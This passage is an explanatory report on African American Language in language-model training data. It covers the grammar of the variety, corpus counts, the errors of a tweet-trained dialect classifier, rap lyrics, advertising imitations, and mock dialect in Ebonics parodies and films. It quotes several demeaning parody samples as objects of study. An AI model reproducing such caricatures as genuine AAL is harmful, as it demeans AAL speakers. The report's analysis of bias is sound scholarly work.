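# Stereotyping and harmful content in African American Language texts used to train language models

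## African American Language and the scraped text that models learn from

Many African Americans, and some other people in the United States, speak African American Language (AAL), a group of closely related varieties of English. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn AAL mostly from web pages that developers collect in bulk. Few of those pages contain AAL, and those that seem to include rap lyrics, advertisements in borrowed slang, and text that imitates AAL speakers to make fun of them. A model trained on this mixture may repeat the stereotypes in it.

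In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) told three models from 2024 (Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o-mini) to play an African American man or woman from a given city who is telling their life story in an interview. The prompt didn't mention poverty or crime, but the ten interviews the researchers read from each model repeatedly included stereotypes about single-parent homes, drug dealers on the corner, and basketball or the military as the way out. The models also underused habitual "be", the form in "he be driving". They used it between 5 and 14 times per 10,000 sentences, compared with about 30 times for AAL speakers in transcripts of real interviews.

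The training text of GPT-4o and Llama 3 is not public, so outsiders cannot trace these stories to particular pages. Open corpora give the best available hint. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of them and found AAL in at most 0.18% of documents. In one widely used corpus, native speakers judged about half of the texts with AAL features unlikely to have been written by a native speaker.

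How models write AAL also depends on the prompt. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral a few samples of real AAL and the opening of a real utterance to complete. Black American annotators rated the results about as authentic as transcripts of human speech and did not find them mocking. Models of that generation could evidently write passable AAL when the prompt included examples. Dunlap and McCoy's prompts included none, so the models had to rely on their training alone.

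### Who speaks AAL, and what to call it

Estimates of how many African Americans speak AAL vary widely. Deas and colleagues cite 80%, Sandoval and colleagues give 80–90%, and McIntyre's university handout, *Notes on African American Vernacular English*, reports 40–70%. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in whom each writer counts as a speaker. In her survey chapter for the online *Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures*, the linguist Lisa Green describes AAL as the language of working-class African Americans. She adds that some people grow up with it, while others use it only in certain close networks. AAL also differs by region. Speakers in southwest Louisiana, for instance, share some patterns with Louisiana Creole.

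Research on AAL in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on adolescent boys in inner cities, although people of all ages speak it. Green also suggests that this emphasis may have encouraged the public to think of AAL as slang and to connect it with street culture.

The names differ for historical and political reasons. The African American scholar Robert L. Williams introduced "Ebonics", from "ebony" and "phonics", in 1975. Linguists never adopted the word, but it was widely used in the news after December 1996, when the school board of Oakland, California, resolved to recognize the language that most of its pupils spoke at home. Academic writers have long used "African American Vernacular English" (AAVE). Some have since dropped the "V", because "vernacular" suggests casual speech. Language Jones' *What's in a name?*, a linguistics blog post, credits Arthur Spears with the argument that the variety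 also has a formal standard register. "African American English" (AAE) and "African American Language" avoid that suggestion, and studies of language models use all these labels for much the same thing.

The variety that African American Language is compared with also has several names, including Standard American English and Mainstream US English. Deas and colleagues call it White Mainstream English (WME) to draw attention to the role of race in deciding whose English counts as standard.

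### Three rules that an imitation can break

Linguists call AAL rule-governed because its speakers agree, mostly without thinking about it, on which sentences are possible. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon teaching resource, gives an example from mainstream English, whose speakers accept "He goes to the store" but reject "He the store go to." These rules describe how people actually talk, and children learn them at home.

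Habitual "be" marks something that happens usually or repeatedly. APiCS's *Uses of the habitual marker* gives the example "She be telling people she eight", meaning that she is always telling people she is eight. The telling takes "be" because it recurs, while the verb is dropped before "eight" because her age is a present fact. Habitual "be" also requires a situation that can recur. Green accepts "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", which is about churches in general, but marks "*The baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" as ungrammatical, because a single pool's location doesn't change.

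Outsiders often treat this "be" as a substitute for "is". During the Oakland dispute, William Raspberry, an African American columnist at the *Washington Post*, wrote a comic dialogue with a cab driver who explains a greeting by saying "I be sayin' hello". In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum points out that the driver is talking about the present moment, so an AAL speaker would say "I'm sayin' hello". Pullum finds the same mistake four times in a column with barely thirty words of invented AAL. The error is hard to detect automatically because the words alone could describe a habit, and only the context shows that they don't.

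Zero copula is the optional omission of "is" or "are", as in "She a teacher". A copula is the verb "to be" when it links a subject to a description. According to Pullum (1997), in *Attacks On Ebonics Overlook The Facts Of Language*, the verb can be dropped only if it is in the present tense and carries no stress, negation or habitual meaning. It also stays at the end of a phrase, as in "what color he is". "Am" stays too, so "I'm your puppet" cannot become "I your puppet". Green, in *Predicative noun phrases*, likewise lists "I'm happy" and "It's a dog" with the verb in place. Russian and Arabic drop the verb under similar conditions.

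Even where dropping "is" or "are" is optional, it follows a pattern. In *On the Boundaries of Linguistic Competence*, Bender (2004) compared nine data sets from New York, Detroit, Texas and California. In nearly all of them, speakers dropped the verb least before a noun ("she a nurse"), more before an "-ing" verb, and most before "gonna". Working-class speakers in the Detroit data dropped it half the time before an "-ing" verb and 79% of the time before "gonna". The middle of the ranking varies a little between studies, but carelessness would not produce roughly the same order across communities.

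Negative concord marks negation more than once in a clause. "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems". AAL uses negative forms where mainstream English uses "ever" or "any" in a negative clause. Italian does something similar in "Non ha telefonato nessuno", literally "not has telephoned no one", and Cockney and many other working-class varieties of English also have negative concord. ORAAL notes that in AAL it can extend across clauses, as in "I wasn't sure that nothing wasn't going to come up". A related construction moves the negative verb to the front of a statement, as in "Ain't nobody gonna find out", which means that nobody will find out. The subject must be indefinite, such as "nobody", so "*Ain't Mary gonna find out" is ungrammatical as a statement.

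An imitation can also go wrong by using these features too often. Pullum stresses that speakers use a feature in one utterance and leave it out of the next. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, measured how often the features occur. They drew 100 stretches of five turns each from recorded interviews, using only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, so that people would talk freely. A linguist checked every turn for five grammatical features, including the three above. Thirty-seven of the 100 stretches contained none of the five, and habitual "be" appeared in just 14 of 500 turns. Text with habitual "be" in every line is therefore suspect, even if each line is plausible on its own.

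### From web page to pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a program gathers by following links. Software then extracts the running text from each page and discards code, menus and layout. This can remove context that would help a reader recognize the kind of page, such as the banner of a humor site.

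Next, a language identifier estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the corpus builders drop pages that score too low. These tools tend to give AAL lower scores than WME. The builders then apply filters, some of which are simple rules about length or forbidden words, while others are trained models that score a page for toxicity or "quality". Deduplication removes repeated pages or passages. The order and strictness of these steps vary between corpora.

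C4 is the corpus that researchers have studied most closely for AAL. Raffel and colleagues released it in 2020 and used it to train the T5 model. They built it from Common Crawl, removing every page that contained any word on a block list. Researchers can see the effect of the list by comparing C4.en, the filtered corpus of about 365 million documents, with C4.en.noBlocklist, which keeps the blocked pages and has about 395 million. The filter removes pages regardless of who used a listed word or why, and it removes a disproportionate share of AAL.

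C4 is old by the standards of the field, but Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models, includes it. Deas and colleagues found that 17% of the AAL documents they collected appear in more than one of their corpora. Deduplicating within a single corpus doesn't remove these overlaps, so one odd page can reach several models.

Normally, no one labels the scraped pages to show who wrote them or whether they were jokes. Deas and colleagues note that song lyrics enter pretraining with no indication of their genre. They also found social media posts in which companies imitate AAL, including one containing the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". During training, the model adjusts its predictions toward whichever token came next, whether the text is ad copy or conversation. Some clues remain in the text itself. A song title at the top of a page may help a model distinguish lyrics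 from conversation, but an advertisement written to look like a friend's message provides fewer clues.

### Scarce, unrepresentative and demeaning text

A model trained on too little AAL will probably handle the variety badly or avoid it. In one example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six open models preferred to continue "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room". De Timmerman and colleagues saw the same tendency when they asked newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, to supply the next turn of real AAL conversations. At least one of the five AAL features they tracked appeared in 5.0–7.5% of the models' turns, compared with 14% of the 100 turns spoken by people. Scarcity is probably only part of the cause. De Timmerman and colleagues also point to reward models, which score answers in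 later training and have been found to favor WME. These outputs contain no insults, but a user may well feel corrected by them.

AAL in a training corpus is unrepresentative when some kinds of it appear out of proportion to their everyday use. Linguists use the term "performative register" for language that people style to project an identity, as rappers and many social media users do. A rap lyric by a fluent speaker is real AAL and may not demean anyone, but a model trained on AAL mainly from lyrics would learn little about how the same rapper talks to a pharmacist. Deas and colleagues use "naturalistic AAL" for text that comes closest to everyday, spontaneous speech, which is the kind least available on the web.

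Demeaning text presents AAL or its speakers as stupid, criminal, comic or otherwise lesser. The clearest example is mock dialect, in which an outsider exaggerates or misuses features of AAL for ridicule. Swearing is a poor sign of demeaning text, because friends can swear at each other in AAL without demeaning anyone, and stereotypes can be expressed without profanity. Dunlap and McCoy's generated life stories scored slightly more positive on average than the human interviews on an automatic measure of sentiment, and those from GPT-4o-mini scored much more positive.

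Demeaning text causes representational harm. De Timmerman and colleagues take this term from Blodgett and colleagues (2020), who use it for cases where a system represents a group less favorably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognize that it exists. Allocational harm, by contrast, deprives people of something concrete, such as a job or a service. A scarcity of African American Language in training text can also cause representational harm if the system fails to recognize the group as a result.

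*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organizations. All 19 rated AAL texts as less professional in tone than Standard American English texts, and rated their writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant for 14 of the models. An employer who screened applications with such a model could reject people because they write in AAL. The study attributes the ratings to attitudes in the training data, which is plausible, but ratings alone cannot show which texts were responsible.

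Demeaning text is more dangerous when a corpus contains little ordinary AAL. A thousand pages of caricature would be a tiny share of the mix beside a million pages of ordinary AAL, but a third of it beside two thousand. Scraping more of the same web adds text without necessarily improving that mix, and Deas and colleagues warn that extra AAL could entrench false ideas about its speakers, particularly if developers gather it without their consent and involvement. Filtering by block list can make ordinary AAL even scarcer, because a list that removes a page for a slur used in abuse also removes the page where two friends use the word with each other.

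## Finding African American Language in web corpora, and who wrote it

Scraped pages aren't labeled by dialect, so counting the AAL in a corpus requires a program that can recognize it. The published counts for C4 and the other open corpora all come from the same statistical model, which was trained on tweets from 2013. It makes many mistakes on web pages, and some are directly relevant to stereotypes because the texts it scores highest for AAL include lists of rappers and heavily exaggerated respelling.

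### How the classifier learned from tweets and the census

In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) had no large collection of tweets already labeled as AAL, so they used the locations people tweeted from instead. Of the 16 billion tweets in their archive, about 90 million had coordinates inside a US census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they removed retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and all tweets from accounts with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million people. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the block group, then averaged these over all of a person's tweets. They considered these averages only a rough guide to the person's own demographics.

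The model then learned four word lists, one for each group, with a probability for every word in each list. Each word of a tweet is treated as coming from one of the four lists, and the model goes through the whole collection 300 times, reassigning every word. A word is more likely to go to the African American list if the same word has often gone there in other tweets, if other words in the same tweet have gone there, or if the writer's neighborhood has a larger share of African American residents. The neighborhood counts for as much as ten extra words, about the length of an average tweet. The words can still outweigh the neighborhood, so if someone in a mostly Black neighborhood writes a tweet without any words typical of the African American list, the model may assign most of it to another list.

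The "Asian" list collected Spanish and other foreign words and was partly a catch-all, but the African American list captured known features of AAL. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and 30 of them fitted the African American list at least as well as the other lists. The exception was "brotha", which had apparently passed into general use. Habitual "be" before a verb was about 12 times as common in tweets by people whose words matched the African American list as in tweets by people whose words matched the white one.

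Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, nonetheless hesitated to call the matching tweets "AAE" because the lists contain words that correlate with where people live. Later researchers call the model a demographic-alignment classifier for the same reason.

### What a score means

The classifier gives each text four scores that add up to one. Blodgett and O'Connor describe the African American score as the proportion of a text's words that the model assigns to the African American list. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the model assigned 80% of the words to that list. It does not mean there is an 80% chance that the text is AAL or that its writer is Black, although papers usually call the scores probabilities.

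A web page has no census data attached, so the assignment of each word depends only on the word itself and its company. For a word w and a list k, the classifier calculates

(N(k) + 1/16) × P(w in k)

where P(w in k) is the word's probability in the list, and N(k) is the number of other words in the text that currently belong to that list. It does this for all four lists, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and repeats the process until the numbers settle. The score of the text is the average over its words.

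Because of N(k), a neutral word's score depends on the other words in the message. For example, a ten-word message might have two words that occur almost only in the African American list and eight that are equally common in all four lists. The formula settles at about 92% African American for each neutral word, and the message scores about 0.93. Most web prose contains plenty of words that lean toward the white list, which lower the score.

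The classifier ignores word order, so it cannot recognize grammar as such. It cannot detect zero copula, as in "She a teacher," because the evidence is a missing word and every English speaker uses the three that remain. A speaker who writes AAL grammar in standard spelling may therefore go undetected, while someone who writes "da" and "wit" in every line will score high. Blodgett and colleagues found that 79% of the words leaning strongly toward the African American list were missing from a very large dictionary, compared with 58% of those leaning toward the white list. Unusual spelling is common in tweets generally, but the African American list depends on it more.

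Even in tweets, AAL grammar was most common somewhat below the highest scores. Blodgett and colleagues counted three constructions, including habitual "be", at each score level. All three became more common up to a score of about 0.7 to 0.8 and then declined. The researchers suggest that the top-scoring tweets may have been too short to contain many grammatical constructions.

To count AAL documents, researchers have to decide from the scores whether each document qualifies. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an early audit of C4, gave each document the label with the highest of the four scores, so a document can count as AAL with a score just above 0.25. The audit labeled 0.07% of C4.en as AAL and 97.8% as white-aligned. Deas and colleagues used the same rule and also got 0.07% for C4.en. Because both teams ran the same model on the same corpus, the match confirms the calculation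 but doesn't show that the classifier is accurate.

For their analyses of grammar and lyrics, Deas and colleagues also included any document with an AAL score above 0.3, to catch pages that are mostly WME but contain some AAL. Many other studies require a score of 0.8. Blodgett and O'Connor used this cut-off to select tweets, and *How AI Fails* (2025) used it when assembling 10,000 AAL tweets to demonstrate bias in a toxicity detector. On web pages, however, the stricter cut-off gives worse results.

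### Counts in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues ran the classifier on twelve open corpora, counting the versions of C4 with and without its block list as one corpus. Four corpora were too large to process in full, so the researchers sampled 250 gigabytes of each. The table gives their published figures.

| Corpus | Model trained on it | Documents examined | Labeled AAL | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
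| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | none given | 176 million | 684,099 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| Dolma | OLMo 1 | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| C4.en.noBlocklist | none given | 395 million | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| The Pile | GPT-J | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4.en | T5 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| Dolmino-mix | OLMo 2 | 165 million | 53,937 | 0.03% |
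| FineWeb (sample) | none given | 38 million | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | OLMo 2 | 238 million | 317,178 | 0.02% |
| OpenWebText | RoBERTa | 8 million | 858 | 0.01% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | DCLM-Baseline | 105 million | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | OpenLLaMA | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | none given | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu is a baseline. It includes only highly educational pages, so it should contain little everyday language. In the other corpora, the shares range from 0.007% to 0.18%, with the highest in RedPajama-v2, a pool of web text with relatively little filtering.

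Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the proportion of Americans who speak AAL, which they put at about 10%. The comparison is loose because AAL speakers also write in WME, and much of the web consists of product descriptions and news reports, which hardly anyone writes in AAL. But even for RedPajama-v2 the gap is more than fiftyfold, and genre seems unlikely to explain all of it.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Dividing the AAL document count by the sample size gives 0.39% for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13% for Olmo-mix, well above the published 0.18% and 0.02%. The low figure for RedPajama is also hard to explain, because RedPajama includes C4, and C4 alone has more than four times as many AAL documents. Further filtering might account for that gap. Correcting these discrepancies would not raise the AAL share of any corpus above 0.5%, so the finding that AAL is scarce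 still holds, but the ranking of the corpora is less certain than it appears in the table.

Adding up the counts would also overstate the amount of distinct AAL text, because 17% of the AAL documents appear in more than one corpus.

Nobody appears to have published such counts for a corpus released in 2025 or 2026, and these newer corpora may contain more or less AAL than older ones. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of bias toward American English, also examined older collections, including C4, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma.

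### Checking the classifier against native speakers

Deas and colleagues tested the labels on texts from C4. They recruited three annotators who described themselves as native AAL speakers and had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. The annotators read 1,054 texts, all with AAL scores of at least 0.5, and rated on a four-point scale whether each reflected AAL. The instructions set a generous standard. A text qualified if any part of it had features that people associate with AAL, whether or not they sounded natural, so a bad imitation would pass. The annotators agreed fairly well. After the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, the annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

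| AAL score | C4 documents | Texts with AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more often than right in every band, and it did worst where its scores were highest. The paper gives no overall rate, but weighting each band in its published table by number of documents gives a rough estimate of 42% correct, or about 25,300 of the 60,204 texts. The lowest-scoring band holds 70% of the documents but supplied only about a tenth of the annotated texts, so sampling error alone could move the overall rate by around seven percentage points in either direction.

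The test also leaves most of the C4 count unchecked. Of the 280,604 documents that Deas and colleagues labeled AAL, nearly four-fifths score below 0.5, and the annotators saw none of those. If the 42% rate also applied to them, labeled documents with AAL features would make up about 0.03% of C4.en instead of 0.07%. The annotators read only texts that the classifier had picked out, so nobody knows how much AAL it missed. The classifier does not take grammar into account, which suggests that it missed some, and those omissions would make the count too low.

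Musicians' names cause many of the false positives. One list of rappers in RedPajama, including Lil Wayne, Lil Baby and Moneybagg Yo, scores 0.80. Deas and colleagues explain that "Lil" resembles words that mark AAL in tweets. They also found pages of abbreviated search terms, which site owners add to attract search engines. Such pages probably explain why accuracy falls as the score rises. A text scores above 0.9 only if it contains hardly any words associated with the other word lists. A list of names can meet that condition because it has few common words, unlike ordinary writing in AAL.

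Computer code can also score high. A fragment in The Pile scores 0.57, and a file header in Olmo-mix made up mostly of number signs scores 0.80. The model learned its vocabulary from tweets, so the score for a page of code may depend on a few stray letters. The Pile fragment repeats a capital "B", and "b" is one of the spellings of "be" that Blodgett and colleagues looked for in AAL tweets. That may be a coincidence, but the classifier does use this sort of evidence.

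Other false positives are real language from other communities. The annotators recognized Hawaiian Creole in a passage with the line "An make us shame cuz we no mo husban". Hawaiian Creole and AAL share spellings such as "dat" and "da". AAL also shares features with the English of white Southerners. The annotators assigned a substantial part of the sample to varieties other than AAL or WME.

The highest-scoring example that Deas and colleagues print, at 0.91, is a review in Dolmino-mix of a CD by the rapper Ludacris. Almost every word has a comic spelling, as in "luda iz da tytest rhyma", and the reviewer refers to "my whyte azz dawgs". The review looks very much like a parody by an outsider. A classifier that relies on spelling will tend to score such a parody above sincere writing, because a parodist respells more words than a speaker would.

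Counting grammatical features avoids some of these errors. Deas and colleagues also used CGEdit, a program that looks for 17 AAL constructions and is reliable enough to compare large collections, though not to judge single documents. They found that negative inversion ("Ain't nobody gonna find out") is extremely rare in C4's AAL documents, although it is fairly common among both urban and rural speakers. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) measures "dialect density", based on the AAL features that linguists have described. As the paper acknowledges, this method misses any feature that academic studies have not covered, and new expressions keep appearing. This problem is worse for a word list from 2013.

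### Rap lyrics and the performative register

Deas and colleagues tried to trace the sources of the AAL documents in C4 by matching their web addresses with a list of about 99,000 popular websites. Only about 5% matched, so most of the text seems to come from sites with few visitors. Most of the matched pages came from entertainment sites, including some that publish lyrics. Many others came from a technology category that includes social media and forums.

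To estimate how much of the text resembles rap, the researchers removed capitals and punctuation from the C4 documents and a large collection of hip hop lyrics. They then counted the documents that shared at least one run of 8 to 13 tokens with the lyrics. At 8 tokens, or roughly six words, 12% of the AAL documents in C4.en overlapped with lyrics, and nearly 15% did without the block list. In the other corpora, about 2% to 50% of AAL documents overlapped at 13 tokens, a stricter test, depending on the corpus.

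Deas and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because the method misses songs outside the collection, censored words and variant spellings such as "goin" for "going". That is reasonable for the longer runs, but a run of six words can also be an ordinary phrase that a songwriter happened to use, and a news article that quotes one line counts as much as a page of lyrics. So the 12% is best taken as the share of documents with some lyric-like wording. In a separate comparison of vocabulary, 3.2% of a sample of 10,000 AAL documents from C4 shared more than 100 different words with a single popular rap song.

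Genre labels do not establish a text's dialect either. Deas and colleagues present one passage from C4.en as an example of hip hop lyrics. It begins "You go dey hear: ha ha! Catch am, catch am!" and reads like Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language from AAL.

Other lyrics in C4 are genuine AAL. "None of my cars ain't rented" uses negative concord as the grammar allows. Deas and colleagues call hip hop an important part of Black culture and identity, but they object to treating lyrics as a sample of how people talk. The performative register is especially common in lyrics and on social media because people there have to convey identity mostly through words. It includes signifying, a tradition of indirect and often playful verbal skill.

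Rappers also choose words for rhyme and rhythm, repeat lines, boast, and often speak as a character. If lyrics supply a large part of the AAL in a corpus, the model's examples of the dialect will mainly be about the subjects of songs. "None of my cars ain't rented" comes from a verse about money and cars, but the grammar would be the same in a sentence about library books.

Unlike pretraining corpora, collections made for research can keep these registers separate. *AAVE A Collection of AAVE* (2023) stores speeches, books and lyrics in separate files, so a user can exclude the lyrics or study them alone.

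The detector may make this imbalance look larger than it is. It was trained on public tweets, many of them also in a performative register, and it gives higher scores to spellings that tweets and lyrics share. An interview in standard spelling would score much lower even if the speaker used AAL grammar throughout. Part of the reason C4's AAL documents resemble lyrics could be that the detector finds lyrics more easily. Tweets from the same project are still a standard for comparison. Dunlap and McCoy, for example, used 1.1 million of them as one of their two samples of human AAL.

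Their other sample was the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a set of recorded interviews that comes much closer to everyday speech. Kendall (2019), in *New Perspectives on African American Language Through Public Corpora*, describes it as the first public corpus of spoken AAL, and it appeared only in January 2018. It is also tiny by pretraining standards. The 48 interviews that met De Timmerman and colleagues' conditions contain about 354,000 tokens, compared with about 156 billion in C4.

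### Advertisements, brand accounts and imitators

A text with real AAL features may not come from an AAL speaker. No program can determine a writer's linguistic background, so Deas and colleagues asked their three annotators whether each text seemed to be written by an AAL speaker. Among the C4.en texts with AAL features, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker, and they thought 70% of those were not written by a human.

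These two figures conflict with the paper's description of its method, which states that annotators rated native authorship only for texts they had already judged to be human-written. If so, none of the doubtful texts could have been non-human, let alone 70%. But the annotation instructions, legible in the first preprint by Deas and colleagues, required an authorship rating whenever part of a text reflected AAL, with no condition that the author be human. The description of the method is therefore probably wrong on this point, and the 70% figure can be kept.

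The rating scale in the instructions gave "language model, advertisement, etc." as examples of non-human authors. One sample text in the interface promotes an instrumental track as "a cool hip hop trap beat", which a music seller might post on hundreds of pages. C4 predates the wide use of chatbots, so most of the non-human texts are more likely to be advertising and automatically assembled pages than language model output.

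About half of the texts with AAL features could plausibly be the work of native speakers. Roughly 36% seemed both non-native and non-human, and the remaining 15% seemed to come from people imitating AAL. This last group is the most likely to contain caricature, and it is much smaller than the 51% of texts that seemed non-native.

Some posts, however, could reasonably be labeled either human-written or non-human. Deas and colleagues place posts by corporate social media accounts, including the "Ball out" advertisement, among the human-written texts, although the instructions to annotators listed advertisements as non-human. The other human-written examples come from forums, where one user wrote "Dat be that real deal Hip Hop!" and told readers to "Put some spect on it!" The researchers say that such texts often exaggerate AAL features.

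These findings depend on how the texts sounded to three annotators. When the researchers reduced the authorship ratings to a yes or no, agreement was substantial, at 0.62. On the original four-point scale it was only 0.10, so the annotators could usually agree on whether a text seemed native but not on how sure to be. In an earlier study by several of the same researchers, annotators rated 21% of AAL texts by real people as unnatural or probably not human-written. Some of the 51% may therefore be the work of native speakers, especially since the instructions told annotators to consider whether the AAL sounded natural. A fluent speaker who exaggerates for effect in a forum post or writes advertisements could easily fail that test.

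## Mock dialect and the derogatory use of dialect features

Some people imitate AAL without making fun of its speakers. White rap fans often borrow it out of admiration, and Black comedians exaggerate it for Black audiences. Linguists tell mockery apart from other imitation by asking what a reader has to believe about the speakers to get the joke. This approach comes from research on Spanish.

### Jane Hill's four strategies

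In the mid-1990s, the anthropologist Jane Hill described in *Mock Spanish* how white Americans in the southwestern United States who spoke only English used bits of Spanish in conversation, even as several states were making English their official language. She found the same habit in films, greeting cards and advertisements, and sorted her examples into four strategies.

"Semantic derogation" gives a neutral or polite Spanish word a joking or insulting meaning. "Adiós" is a polite goodbye, but a pest control company in Tucson advertised with "Adios, cucaracha" and a picture of a fleeing cockroach. "Euphemism" uses a rude Spanish expression where the English one would seem too crude, as on a coffee mug that reads "Caca de Toro". "Affixing" adds "el" or "-o" to English words, as in "No problemo" (the Spanish word is "problema"). "Hyperanglicization" is absurd mispronunciation, often to make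 a pun. One Christmas card showed a flea-ridden chihuahua in a sombrero and wished the reader "Fleas Navidad".

Hill explains Mock Spanish through indexicality, the way a word or an accent points to a kind of person. Mock Spanish makes its users seem funny, relaxed and worldly, as they readily acknowledge, but it also evokes a stereotype of Spanish speakers as lazy, dirty or dishonest, though users deny that it does.

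Hill gives the example of a Tucson furniture store that announced a sale with the words "For Pesos". The store obviously wanted dollars, so readers had to work out that the phrase meant "cheap". They could do so only if they already thought of pesos as nearly worthless, and "For Yen" would not have worked. Hill concludes that people need the negative image to get the joke, and that each laugh keeps the image available for the next joke.

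Hill inferred this from the jokes themselves and did not test what people had in mind when they laughed. The inference is convincing for the chihuahua in the sombrero but weaker for "No problemo", which a child can enjoy without picturing a Spanish speaker. Some critics pointed out that Americans also joke in mock French, with phrases like "Mercy Buckets". Hill replied that such jokes are scattered, whereas people keep producing new Mock Spanish by the same few methods. She urged researchers to look for similar systems aimed at African Americans.

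### Parodies of Ebonics after the Oakland resolution

After the Oakland school board's resolution of December 1996, messages on America Online described Ebonics as "lazy English" and "fractured slang", according to Discover. *The Economist* ran a story headed "The Ebonics virus", which Pullum calls a tasteless reference to the Ebola outbreak in Zaire. People also posted parodies on the web.

Ronkin and Karn (1999), in *Mock Ebonics*, examined 23 web pages of these parodies, totaling 270,188 words, and studied nine closely. Those nine contained 225,726 words, an average of about 25,000 each. Because the pages were so long, some parodists had probably converted existing texts instead of writing new ones, perhaps with software. The Jive filter, a program that turned ordinary English into mock Black speech, dates from 1986.

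Drawing on work on Mock Spanish, Ronkin and Karn identified four kinds of strategy, which involve spelling and sound, grammar, meaning, and pragmatics (how people use language in a particular situation). One of the parodies rewrites Plato's *Apology*, Socrates' defense speech at his trial. *The Superficial and Deep* (2021), a prize-winning student essay from Cleveland, quotes a sentence of this parody from Ronkin and Karn's article alongside the ordinary translation. The parody sentence can illustrate all four kinds of strategy.

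| Strategy | Translation | Parody | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and sound | "I know that", "was" | "Ah know dat", "wuz" | "Dat" reflects a real AAL pronunciation. "Wuz" reflects how most Americans say "was". |
| Grammar | "you have felt" | "ya' gots felt" | The parodist swaps "have" for "gots", as if they were always interchangeable. AAL speakers don't use "gots" this way. |
| Meaning | "O men of Athens" | "O dudes o' Athens" | Slang makes a solemn form of address sound trivial. |
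| Pragmatics | A defendant's formal speech | The same speech, with formal phrases such as "cannot tell" left in | The reader has to find this voice absurd in a setting that calls for careful reasoning. |

"Wuz" is an example of eye dialect, a respelling that makes a speaker look uneducated without showing any difference in pronunciation. Some writers also use the term for spellings like "dat". Distinguishing them is more useful, because "dat" represents a pronunciation that speakers actually use.

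Ronkin and Karn conclude that the parodies present Ebonics as defective and its users as inferior. They also argue that the parodists shifted the blame for Black pupils' poor results from a racist society to the pupils and their communities. Their sample is small and comes from a single controversy, so it is better evidence of how these parodies work than of how common they are.

People can also mock AAL without imitating it. *'Geekonics' Is Just a Beginning* (Woestendiek, 1997), a spoof in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, announced that the San Jose school board had made computer jargon an official second language. The spoof makes fun of the Oakland decision but uses the dialect of programmers, so a classifier that looks for AAL vocabulary would be unlikely to flag it.

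### Minstrelsy in films

In nineteenth-century minstrel shows, white performers blackened their faces with burnt cork and played comic Black characters from the South. Bucholtz and Lopez (2011), in *Performing blackness, forming whiteness*, argue that Hollywood has continued the tradition through language, usually without the makeup, which they call "linguistic minstrelsy". They draw on 59 films released between 1976 and 2008, each with at least one middle-class white character who uses features of AAL.

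The actors vary widely, but most draw on the same small set of features. "Yo" is extremely common in nearly every film from the 1990s onward. Many of the other recurring words are about sex or violence and often come with profanity. Words that few outsiders know, such as "saddity" (stuck-up), don't appear. The characters drop "is" and use multiple negation, but they rarely use the more complex parts of AAL grammar. The exception is habitual "be", which appears fairly often, though sometimes only as a substitute for "is" or "are". Some actors also get the accent wrong by extending the vowel of "rahd" (for "ride") to words like "right", which is more typical of white Southerners than of AAL speakers.

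These films differ from the old minstrel shows because they also make fun of the imitator. In *Bringing Down the House* (2003), Steve Martin plays an uptight lawyer who puts on hip hop clothes to get into a Black nightclub and uses stale slang such as "dig". The audience laughs at how badly he does it, but Bucholtz and Lopez argue that the joke still depends on the stereotype of the tough, sexually confident Black man he fails to be. They add that this kind of parody may do more damage than the old kind, since the filmmakers can say they were only laughing at a white man.

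That last claim is hard to assess because Bucholtz and Lopez analyzed the films, not viewers' reactions. Their list of features is firmer evidence and can be used to check web text for imitation. Negative inversion ("Ain't nobody gonna find out") is rare in the films and extremely rare in the C4 documents classified as AAL. This could mean that many of those documents are imitations, but given the classifier's error rate, it is at least as likely that many weren't AAL at all.

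### Brands that borrow AAL

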